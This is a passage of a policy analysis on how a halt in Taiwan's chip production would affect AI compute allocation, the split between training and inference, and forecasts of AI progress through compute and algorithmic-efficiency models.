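An export ban that covered allies could easily backfire. South Korea could respond by withholding high-bandwidth memory, and the Netherlands by withholding EUV machines. Limits on renting cloud computing to foreign companies might free more chips than a ban would, since they would apply to chips already installed.

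There has been little planning for such a shortage. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) argues that American industry uses too many types of chips to stockpile them like oil, and raises the question of whether a more limited "smart" reserve would be feasible. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of compute a national security priority. Neither is an emergency plan for dividing up AI compute, and no government seems to have published one.

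A warehouse of AI chips would be a poor reserve. One million H100-equivalents, about 2 percent of the world's stock, would cost up to $30 billion at H100 prices and lose value every year while sitting idle. A government could instead pay cloud companies for the right to take over a fixed number of chips in an emergency, and the chips would stay in use until then. Spare power supplies, pumps and connectors would be worth storing, because they are cheap and age slowly.

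### An order for the decisions

Essential services, such as emergency dispatch, hospitals, the power grid and defense against cyberattacks, should get chips first because failures there could kill people within days. These services probably need only a small share of the world's compute, though nobody seems to have measured it. Setting aside 1 percent of running chips for them would provide 420,000 H100-equivalents, more than all of Colossus 1.

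The set-aside would most obviously fail if every user claimed to be essential. The Pentagon estimated its number of priority ratings from its number of prime contracts, which suggests that it rates nearly all of them. DO orders have equal priority with one another, so a DO rating helps little when most orders in the queue have one. A fixed cap on the set-aside would help, as would making each claim expire after a few months unless the user renewed it.

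The next step should be a shared pool of spare parts, set up before companies have time to hoard them. Companies would be tempted to hide their stocks, or to use them up and then rely on the pool, so a company's right to draw parts should depend on how many it has put in. Competitors who coordinate like this also risk breaking antitrust law. The Defense Production Act offers some protection through voluntary agreements, but Russell found that the pandemic agreement took so long to set up that it made no meaningful difference. An agreement on server parts would therefore have to be in place before the halt.

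The decision about who gets new chips has to be made within the first few months, when the few surviving packaging lines fill their order books. There is a good case for first serving the companies that can restore supply, including toolmakers, memory makers and the engineers adapting chip designs to other foundries. They need ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and helping them early increases the supply for everyone later. An auction could distribute the rest, perhaps with a limit on how much any one buyer could win.

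Government control over new chips would invite favoritism. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic unless the company dropped its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein observes that a threat like this can work even if the government would lose in court. Such a threat would be far more effective against a company that also needed the government's permission to get chips. Publishing the rules and every allocation would reduce this risk but not remove it.

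Decisions about who gets time on existing chips can wait longest, because contracts already cover most of that time. It is also by far the largest pool, so mistakes in allocating it would do the most harm. The sensible default is to honor the contracts, allocate time by price as they expire, and reserve some for public research. The main danger is that owners would let contracts lapse and give the chips to their own labs. Requiring owners to offer part of the expiring capacity to outside bidders would limit this, but in the United States that would probably take a new law or the untested allocation power.

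## Dividing chips between training new models and running existing ones

During a halt, a developer could still train a much larger model by moving chips from serving users to training. If OpenAI moved half of its inference chips to a single training run, that run could be about six times as large as usual. But OpenAI could do this only once, and it would risk the revenue that pays for its research.

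### How developers split their compute

Developers use chips for experiments, for inference, and for final training runs, which produce the models they release. Experiments here include testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released.

Companies rarely publish the split. The best recent evidence is Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion and that less than a third of it went to serving customers. The other figures in the table are Epoch AI estimates based mainly on press reports.

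| | Training and experiments | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50–60% of the total | 40–50% of the total | 40–50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than $3 billion | under 33% |

OpenAI shifted toward inference and Anthropic shifted away from it, so there is no common trend to project. The OpenAI figures leave out the chips that Microsoft and other cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's models to their customers. Epoch AI thinks these might add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total, which would raise its inference share for 2025 closer to 60 percent. OpenAI doesn't control those chips, so it couldn't move them to training.

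Final training runs take up a small part of AI developers' spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, they found 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. Experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. There are no comparable figures for 2026.

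Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. A model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a bug in a program. Software scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, even though it serves no customers. Reinforcement learning also gets less work out of each chip than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume that it achieves 1 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training.

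Developers also run finished models for their own staff. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. This use could reasonably count as either research or inference.

### What one developer could do with a fixed fleet

Suppose the fabs stop in December 2026 and OpenAI is left with 6 million H100-equivalents, half of them for research and half for inference. If a tenth of the research chips work on final training runs, that makes 300,000. The size of a run is

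chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds,

where utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. The table assumes 30 percent utilization.

| Chips on the run | Three months (FLOP) | Six months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million (a tenth of research chips) | 7 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.8 million (the same, plus half of inference chips) | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 8.4 × 10²⁷ |
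| 3 million (all research chips) | 7 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 4.5 million (all research chips, plus half of inference chips) | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |

For comparison, the largest training run with a public estimate in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Developers have probably done larger runs since. Every number in the table would be a third as large for a run that consisted mostly of reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization.

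Moving half of the inference chips to training would make the usual training run six times larger. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so this equals about 13 months of normal growth. But the next run would have the same 1.8 million chips, so it could be no larger. Moving the other half would enlarge it another 1.8-fold but leave no chips to run ChatGPT. Doubling the length of a run also gives only a one-time increase, and it delays the model by three months.

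The gain is much smaller if the developer has already put all its research chips on the run. In that case, adding half of the inference chips makes the run only 1.5 times larger, equal to about three months of growth. OpenAI could instead take the 1.5 million chips from its experiments. This would preserve its revenue but slow its search for better algorithms.

### Why the chips are not interchangeable

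The table treats every chip as equally useful for training, so it overstates the compute available for training. OpenAI notes that frontier training, high-volume inference and always-on agents need different chips, networks and power. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results and wait for one another, so a few slow chips or links can slow the whole run. Inference consists of separate requests, each of which a single rack or even one server can often handle. Most experiments are also small enough to run on an older cluster.

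OpenAI keeps its rented chips for several years, according to Epoch AI, so its fleet is a mix of generations. The older chips can serve smaller models and run experiments even when they are a poor fit for the largest training runs. A chip's location probably limits its use more than its age does, though, since most of the world's AI compute dates from 2025 or 2026.

The largest single site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were due to reach about 1 million each in October and November 2026. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

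OpenAI has no single site that could hold the 1.8 million chips in the example. A three-month run using all of Abilene could reach 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about half the table's figure for 1.8 million chips. For a larger run, OpenAI would have to use several sites, and the slower links between them might lower utilization.

A halt would also stop the growth of these sites. Google's Goodnight site is due to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. Without new chips, their owners could fill them only by moving servers from other data centers. That might be worth doing for a very large training run, but the servers would be out of use during the move, and some would break.

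### Why developers can't simply stop serving users

Inference earns far more than its chips cost. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers, so each dollar of that spending brought in more than five dollars of revenue. If it had served half as many requests at the same prices, its revenue would have fallen to about $8 billion, less than its total compute bill.

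Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter to avoid turning customers away. This was about half of its compute bill for the quarter, and it turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Demand also grows as models get better, because customers can give them longer and harder tasks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, grows roughly tenfold a year at a fixed price and model size. The estimate is very uncertain, and demand would presumably grow more slowly if better models stopped arriving. But if tenfold growth continued at first, a developer that always put serving customers first would quickly run out of chips for research. Demand would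 double every 3.6 months, and since OpenAI uses about half of its fleet for inference, serving would take up the whole fleet within four months.

### Starving training or charging users more

The first outcome, in which serving leaves too few chips for training, would happen only if a developer kept its prices and limits unchanged while demand grew enormously. Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and shift work to whichever is best as new releases come out. A developer that stopped training would probably lose those customers once a rival released a better model.

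The alternative is to protect training and charge users more. If a developer moves a share *m* of its inference chips to training, it keeps its revenue as long as prices rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − *m*).

Moving half of the chips from running models to training them means doubling prices. That would be hard in an ordinary year, but if demand at the old price had grown tenfold while capacity stayed the same, a developer would have to turn away nine-tenths of that demand anyway. A halt in chip production therefore makes it easier to raise prices and keep chips for training.

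Customers will pay only so much for AI. Businesses were already balking at its cost in June 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called their concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far," according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). If prices rose, some would switch to cheaper models that anyone can download, but the price of using those would rise too because they also need chips.

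Anthropic's behavior in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of how an AI company divides scarce chips. It was short of chips in the first half of the year, when its revenue more than doubled from one quarter to the next. According to Epoch AI, it reduced users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that it also scheduled training around peak hours. Yet inference's share of its compute seems to have fallen from the year before. The evidence is modest, because the figures for the two years come from different kinds of sources and Anthropic was still adding chips. OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in 2025, so its research compute grew even as inference took a larger share. Neither company has had to shrink one use to expand the other.

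Developers still seem more likely to protect training, at least in the first year of a halt. The main exception would be a developer that relies on investors to cover its losses. If a war crashed the financial markets, that developer might need every paying customer it could serve. Anthropic is in a stronger position. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, while its compute commitments for the next 12 months were $69.8 billion. Some of those commitments are for capacity that would never arrive in a halt, and Anthropic presumably wouldn't have to pay for all of it.

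Free users would probably lose access first, or get much tighter limits. Paying users would face higher prices, and many would move to smaller models. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for its large Fable 5.1 model and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. If those prices are roughly proportional to the computing each model uses, moving a user from Fable to Sonnet frees about four-fifths of the chips that were serving that user.

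Limiting long tasks would free even more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the main Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second if each request came with a short text, but only 500 million if each came with a very long one. An agent that works through a large body of code needs long texts, so a developer could free a lot of chips by restricting agents, but agents are what businesses pay most for.

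### Getting more inference from the same chips

Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw compute can do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Nearly all of that gain seems to come from new chips. Epoch AI measured this capacity by combining sales data with an index that rates each type of chip on its speed, its memory and its links to other chips. Newer designs score better on memory and links. If the supply of new chips stopped, raw compute would stop growing, and so would most or all of the growth in how much of this work each unit can do.

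Software can still get more out of existing chips, and how much depends on what limits their speed. A model first processes the whole request at once, and this stage is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. The model then generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and its record of the conversation from memory, so memory speed limits this stage and much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle.

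Two common techniques make use of that idle hardware. With chunked prefill, the chip starts processing the next requests while it generates answers to earlier ones. With speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. In Epoch AI's model, speculative decoding multiplies output by about 1.6 to 2. But most large providers probably use it already, so they couldn't get the same gain again during a halt.

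Further software improvements can raise a chip's output only so far if the AI model stays the same. When Epoch AI fitted its model of chip performance to real tests, the chips reached about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed. Perfect software could therefore raise output at most 1.5-fold where arithmetic is the limit and 3.3-fold where memory is. The real gain would be smaller, since part of the memory shortfall comes from time that chips spend communicating with one another.

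Memory size is a separate problem for agents, because the record of a long conversation can fill a chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis describes software that moves part of the record to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. Operators couldn't add HBM to a finished chip, but they might be able to add ordinary memory and drives to existing servers, since factories in South Korea could keep making both during a halt in Taiwan.

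Changing the models would help more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. New chips account for little of this, since they deliver only about 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year. Some of the fall may reflect thinner profit margins, but much of it must come from smaller models that match the performance of older, larger ones. Developers could keep making such models on the chips they have. After a year or two without new chips, users might well pay less for the abilities of a 2026 model but find access to the best new models expensive and tightly limited.

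## Turning slower compute growth into slower AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which AI improves about half as fast if computing power grows half as fast. This rule is harder to apply to a halt in Taiwan's chip production, because computing power would stop growing altogether. The equations behind the rule imply that algorithms would still improve, but more slowly each year, whereas the rule taken literally predicts no progress at all.

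The model measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do many tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is how long the work takes a person, and an AI agent usually finishes it several times faster.

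### From compute to time horizons

The model has two parts. The first makes the time horizon depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling *A* has the same effect on *Y* as doubling *C*.

The second part describes how algorithms improve. Researchers find better ones by running experiments, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The model borrows a standard equation from the economics of growth:

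growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

*E* is experiment compute, *λ* measures how much running more experiments helps, *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and *k* is a constant. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 a year means multiplying by e^1.1, or about 3, each year.

Suppose experiment compute grows steadily. The top of the fraction then grows at *λ* times the growth rate of *E*, and the bottom at *β* times the growth rate of *A*. If the top grows faster, algorithmic progress speeds up, which makes the bottom grow faster too. If the bottom grows faster, progress slows down. Progress therefore settles at the rate where the two are equal:

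growth rate of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *E*

To get back to the time horizon, suppose that 1 percent more effective compute lengthens it by *γ* percent. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute.

If *γ*, *λ* and *β* are constant, progress is proportional to the growth of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. With these values, time horizons would grow nearly as fast as research compute, as they did at OpenAI from 2018 to 2025.

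That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because both trends were steady throughout and so the data don't show what happens when compute growth slows. The claim that less compute would cause less progress comes from the equations.

The equations also assume that experiment compute alone limits research. When the researchers add human staff as a second input, halving the growth of compute slows progress by about 45 percent instead of 50. By the same arithmetic, if compute stopped growing while staff kept growing, progress would eventually slow to about a tenth of its old pace.

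### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *γ* is constant using two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes that use the same algorithms, so *A* stays fixed while *C* varies. If *γ* is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

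They measured Llama's time horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other horizons from scores on standard benchmarks. They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the larger models had less data relative to their size. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss, a measure of prediction error. The R² then rose to 0.949.

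This is a decent fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it is based on only two model families, and some of the flattening remained. A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Using that curve raises the forecast delay in reaching one-week tasks from two years to seven in the researchers' scenario for slower compute growth.

The test also covers only the link between effective compute and time horizons, not the equation for algorithmic progress. That equation matters more in a halt because algorithms would then be the main thing still improving.

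### The forecast and METR's newer measurements

Whitfill and colleagues turned the rule into dates using OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute. These imply that compute will keep growing at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. With that slowdown, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at the historical rate. At 80 percent reliability, the slowdown would delay the same milestone by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI passes the easier ones before most of the slowdown.

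Progress since then has been much faster than either forecast. In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A working month is about four working weeks, or two more doublings, so at that pace AI would reach one-month tasks around the middle of 2027, roughly two years earlier than in the forecast without a slowdown.

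In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019 and 130.8 days for the period since 2023. Over three years, the slower rate compounds to about 48-fold growth and the faster rate to about 330-fold.

| Time horizon doubles every | Growth in three years |
|---|---|
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 48-fold |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 330-fold |
| 3.6 months (latest) | 1,000-fold |

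The doubling times seem solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and they changed by less than 10 percent. The time horizons are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the latest pace, an error that large would shift the date for one-month tasks by about four months.

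Raising the time horizon by a given multiple may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so models got through that range easily. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, as a constant *γ* requires. GPT-5's time horizon had already passed 30 minutes in 2025, so the easy range can't explain the fast doublings of 2026.

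A larger doubt is whether time horizons reflect ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks AI manages at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam finds that this gap is growing. A constant gap would hardly affect a comparison between a halt and the no-halt path, because both would start equally far behind, but a growing one could. METR's own update also supports the doubt about ordinary work. AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

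The recent speed-up also fits poorly with the rule. Time horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Time horizons and compute used to grow at nearly the same rate, so compute should now be growing about tenfold a year as well. Yet OpenAI's fleet only quadrupled in 2025, and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports a similar break in a different measure, how well OpenAI's base models predict a fixed set of the company's own code. The models' error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

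Some of this may be temporary, for example if developers have been moving compute into more productive kinds of training. But AI is probably also speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates progress at Anthropic is about twice its historical rate and attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. A model in which only experiment compute drives research leaves out this effect, so it could overstate the damage from a halt.

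### Why the rule fails when compute stops growing

The proportional rule describes a steady state, in which algorithms have had time to adjust to the growth of compute. Whitfill and colleagues note that this adjustment is normally half complete within months. But its speed is proportional to the growth of experiment compute, so if that growth falls to zero, algorithmic progress slows over years toward zero but never reaches it. Estimating the effect of a halt therefore requires the original equation.

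With experiment compute constant, *k* × *E*^*λ* is constant too. Set *A* to 1 when the halt begins and call its growth rate at that moment *g*. The equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *g* / *A*^*β*.

The quantity *A*^*β* grows *β* times as fast as *A*, in percentage terms. Its growth rate is therefore *βg* / *A*^*β*, so it rises by the same absolute amount, *βg*, every year. After *t* years it equals 1 + *βgt*, which gives

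*A* = (1 + *βgt*)^(1/*β*).

The formula passes two simple checks. At the start, *A* is 1 and grows at rate *g*. As *β* approaches zero, the case where ideas never get harder to find, the formula approaches e^(*gt*), or ordinary exponential growth.

Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 2^*β* times as much research as the one before. If *β* is 1 and compute is constant, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table uses a starting rate of 1.1, which means threefold growth a year.

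| How fast ideas get harder | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*β* = 0) | 1.7 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |
| *β* = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| *β* = 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| *β* = 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

With *β* at 1, algorithms become 4.3 times as efficient over three years of constant compute, compared with 27 times if their efficiency had kept tripling each year. Assuming that tripling continues through a long halt in compute growth is therefore far too optimistic. For a six-month interruption, the choice of *β* barely matters.

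The starting rate affects the three-year gain less than one might expect. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their own data that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which would raise the gain only from 4.3-fold to 4.8-fold. But their 95 percent interval is very wide, from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, and gives gains of 3-fold to 12-fold.

*β* is harder to estimate. In a steady state, progress depends only on the ratio *λ*/*β*, so data from years of steady growth reveal the ratio but tell us almost nothing about *β* alone. The estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI is equally consistent with a *β* of 0.5, 1 or 2. The value of 1 is a convenient middle case that isn't based on any measurement.

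A developer that got chips from others would progress faster. If its experiment compute rose by a factor *m* at the start of the halt and then stayed constant, *g* would be multiplied by *m*^*λ*. If OpenAI got a tenth of other users' chips, for example, its fleet would be 1.6 times as large. With *β* at 1 and *λ* at 0.95, its algorithms would then become about 6 times as efficient in three years, instead of 4.3 times. Other developers, however, would have fewer chips for research.

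### Applying new algorithms only to future training

A better algorithm has an effect only once a developer spends compute on training with it, so it doesn't improve models that already exist. Multiplying *A* by *C* obscures this if *C* is all the training compute a developer has ever used, because an algorithm discovered today would then count as improving training that finished years ago.

The AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes, multiplies its terms in this way. It predicts when AI could automate coding and then AI research as a whole. A 2026 variant of the model, built to study sudden cuts in compute, treats effective compute as a stock that training adds to:

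yearly increase in *K* = *A* × *P*

*K* is the effective compute a developer has accumulated in its best model, and *P* is the raw training compute it uses per year. New algorithms increase the effective compute gained from each later unit of raw compute, but not from past training.

The difference matters most when a developer suddenly loses chips. The multiplied version can represent a tenfold cut in two ways, and both give wrong results. Dividing all past training compute by ten immediately makes the developer's best model worse, even though the developer still has that model. Leaving past compute unchanged lets new algorithms make it more effective without any further training, so the cut appears to slow progress by only about half or less. Treating *K* as a stock avoids both errors.

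A halt also looks less gloomy in the stock version. When training compute has been growing quickly, the whole stock equals only a few months of training at the current rate, so three more years at that rate add a lot, even without new chips. With *g* at 1.1 and *β* at 1, algorithms are on average 2.65 times as efficient over the three years as at the start, so those years add as much effective compute as 7.95 years of training with the original algorithms. The starting stock equals 1 / (1.1 + *p*) years of that training, where *p* is the earlier growth rate of *P*. *K* would therefore grow to about 17 times its starting size if training compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, and to about 23 times if it had been growing fivefold.

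A developer that started each new model from scratch, with training runs no longer than before, would get only the 4.3-fold gain from better algorithms. With *γ* at 0.45, its time horizon would roughly double in three years. A developer that kept training the same model could reach almost four times the original horizon. On even the slowest trend in METR's data, the horizon would grow 48-fold over the same three years.

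Actual developers would probably fall between these cases. They already improve existing models with further training, but a new architecture can require starting again. The variant treats all of AI's history as one continuous training run, so it somewhat overstates the progress a developer short of chips could make.

### What a tenfold cut would do

The variant's best-known estimate is that AI would progress about 6 times more slowly with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Research compute here covers the chips for experiments, for final training runs and for AI agents that do research, and the estimate is for a case where all three shrink by the same proportion.

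The factor of 6 compares how long AI would take to get from one milestone to the next in two cases. In the baseline, compute stays at the level it had when AI reached the first milestone. In the other case, compute drops to a tenth of that level and stays there. Compute growth has therefore stopped even in the baseline, and the factor measures the additional slowdown from losing nine-tenths of existing chips. It doesn't measure the effect of losing Taiwan's fabs, which would leave those chips running.

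The factor, *N*, follows from the same equation for algorithmic progress. Let *ε* measure how strongly research effort responds to compute, so that a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor of 10^*ε*. This is the same quantity as *λ*, but it is usually smaller here because people and AI agents also contribute to research.

A developer with fewer chips needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and better algorithms are harder to improve further. Comparing the two cases at the same level of capability gives

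*N* = 10^*ε* × (*A*₂ / *A*₁)^*β*,

where *A*₁ is the efficiency of the algorithms in the baseline and *A*₂ their efficiency after the cut.

To find that ratio, note that *K* grows at the rate *A* × *P* / *K*. With *P* constant, this settles down to the growth rate of *A*. At the same *K*, the case with the cut has a tenth of the training compute and progresses at 1/*N* of the speed, so *A*₂ / *A*₁ must equal 10/*N*. Substituting this gives *N*^(1 + *β*) = 10^(*ε* + *β*), and therefore

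*N* = 10^((*ε* + *β*) / (1 + *β*)).

The result makes sense at both extremes. If better algorithms are almost impossible to find, *β* is very large and progress slows by the full factor of ten. If ideas never get harder to find, *β* is zero and *N* is the reduction in research effort, 10^*ε*.

| Response of research to compute | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ε* = 0.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
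| *ε* = 0.55 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| *ε* = 0.95 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The bottom row is close to what Whitfill and colleagues' main model implies, since compute is the only input to research in that model. The top row is close to the version of their model that includes human staff, where compute has about a third of the weight. The published median of 6 falls between the two.

That median comes from simulations with many combinations of parameters. With the parameters at their median values, *N* varied only from 5.2 to about 6 depending on how advanced AI was when the cut came. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current pace of algorithmic progress. The estimate of how research responds to compute is also weak, because the modelers based it on a poll of AI researchers.

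The formula is more useful for a halt when applied to smaller cuts. If compute is cut by a factor of *m*, each step of progress takes *m*^((*ε* + *β*) / (1 + *β*)) times as long, and the median of 6 for a tenfold cut implies an exponent of about 0.78. In the middle case, chip failures would remove 14 percent of the installed base after three years, and each step would take about 12 percent longer than if every chip still worked. In the pessimistic case, they would remove almost 40 percent, and each step would take about 45 percent longer. Both delay estimates are slightly too high, because the formula assumes a sudden cut and chips would fail gradually. A developer that suddenly lost half its chips to a government order or a richer rival would need about 1.7 times as long for each step.

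## Judging whether better algorithms would make up the loss

Algorithms would improve even without a halt in chip production, so they could make up for lost chips only by improving faster than they otherwise would. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year while compute grows 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. If compute then stopped growing, algorithms would have to become 7.5 times as efficient each year to maintain that pace.

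| Yearly algorithmic progress without a halt | Progress needed with compute frozen | Required speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 1.8 times |
| 10-fold | 25-fold | 1.4 times |

The last column compares doublings per year. If algorithms are already improving quickly, a smaller speed-up would make up the loss, because compute then contributes a smaller share of the progress.

### How fast algorithms improve

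Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. If last year's methods took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a given score and this year's take a third of that, progress was threefold. The measure also includes gains from better training data, so the term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is about threefold a year. It draws on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes later stages of training and gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*,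 Anson Ho's best guess for all training combined is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, has contributed a great deal since 2024, but developers publish little about how much compute it takes. MIRI's figure measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Matching a model is easier than surpassing it, since a developer can learn from the existing model.

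Thin data explains much of the rest. Outsiders often have to guess a model's training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. With so few models to compare, a single pair can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, which would imply that algorithms improve 5¹²-fold, or more than 200-million-fold, a year. Ho also concedes that the threefold estimate wrongly assumed that every lab's methods were equally good, and that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

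### Why progress might continue or slow

A chip shortage wouldn't leave fewer ideas to find, and it would give researchers a reason to look for ones that need less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that labs may have developed algorithms that work well at large scale because they were scaling up compute. With a fixed number of chips, they would presumably look for algorithms that work well at the scale they have. AI systems also do a growing part of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do all of it, software progress could keep accelerating even if hardware stayed constant.

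However, researchers need chips to test their ideas. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, according to an OpenAI researcher whom Ho cites. Others greatly improve large models but not small ones, so a lab that runs only small tests might discard them.

AI systems that do research would need chips too. In the model used in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), a lab can run more of these systems only if it sets aside more chips or its algorithms become more efficient. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. If agents started out using 1 percent of a fixed supply of chips and their use kept growing at that rate, they would use all of it in under seven months.

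### Gains that appear only at scale

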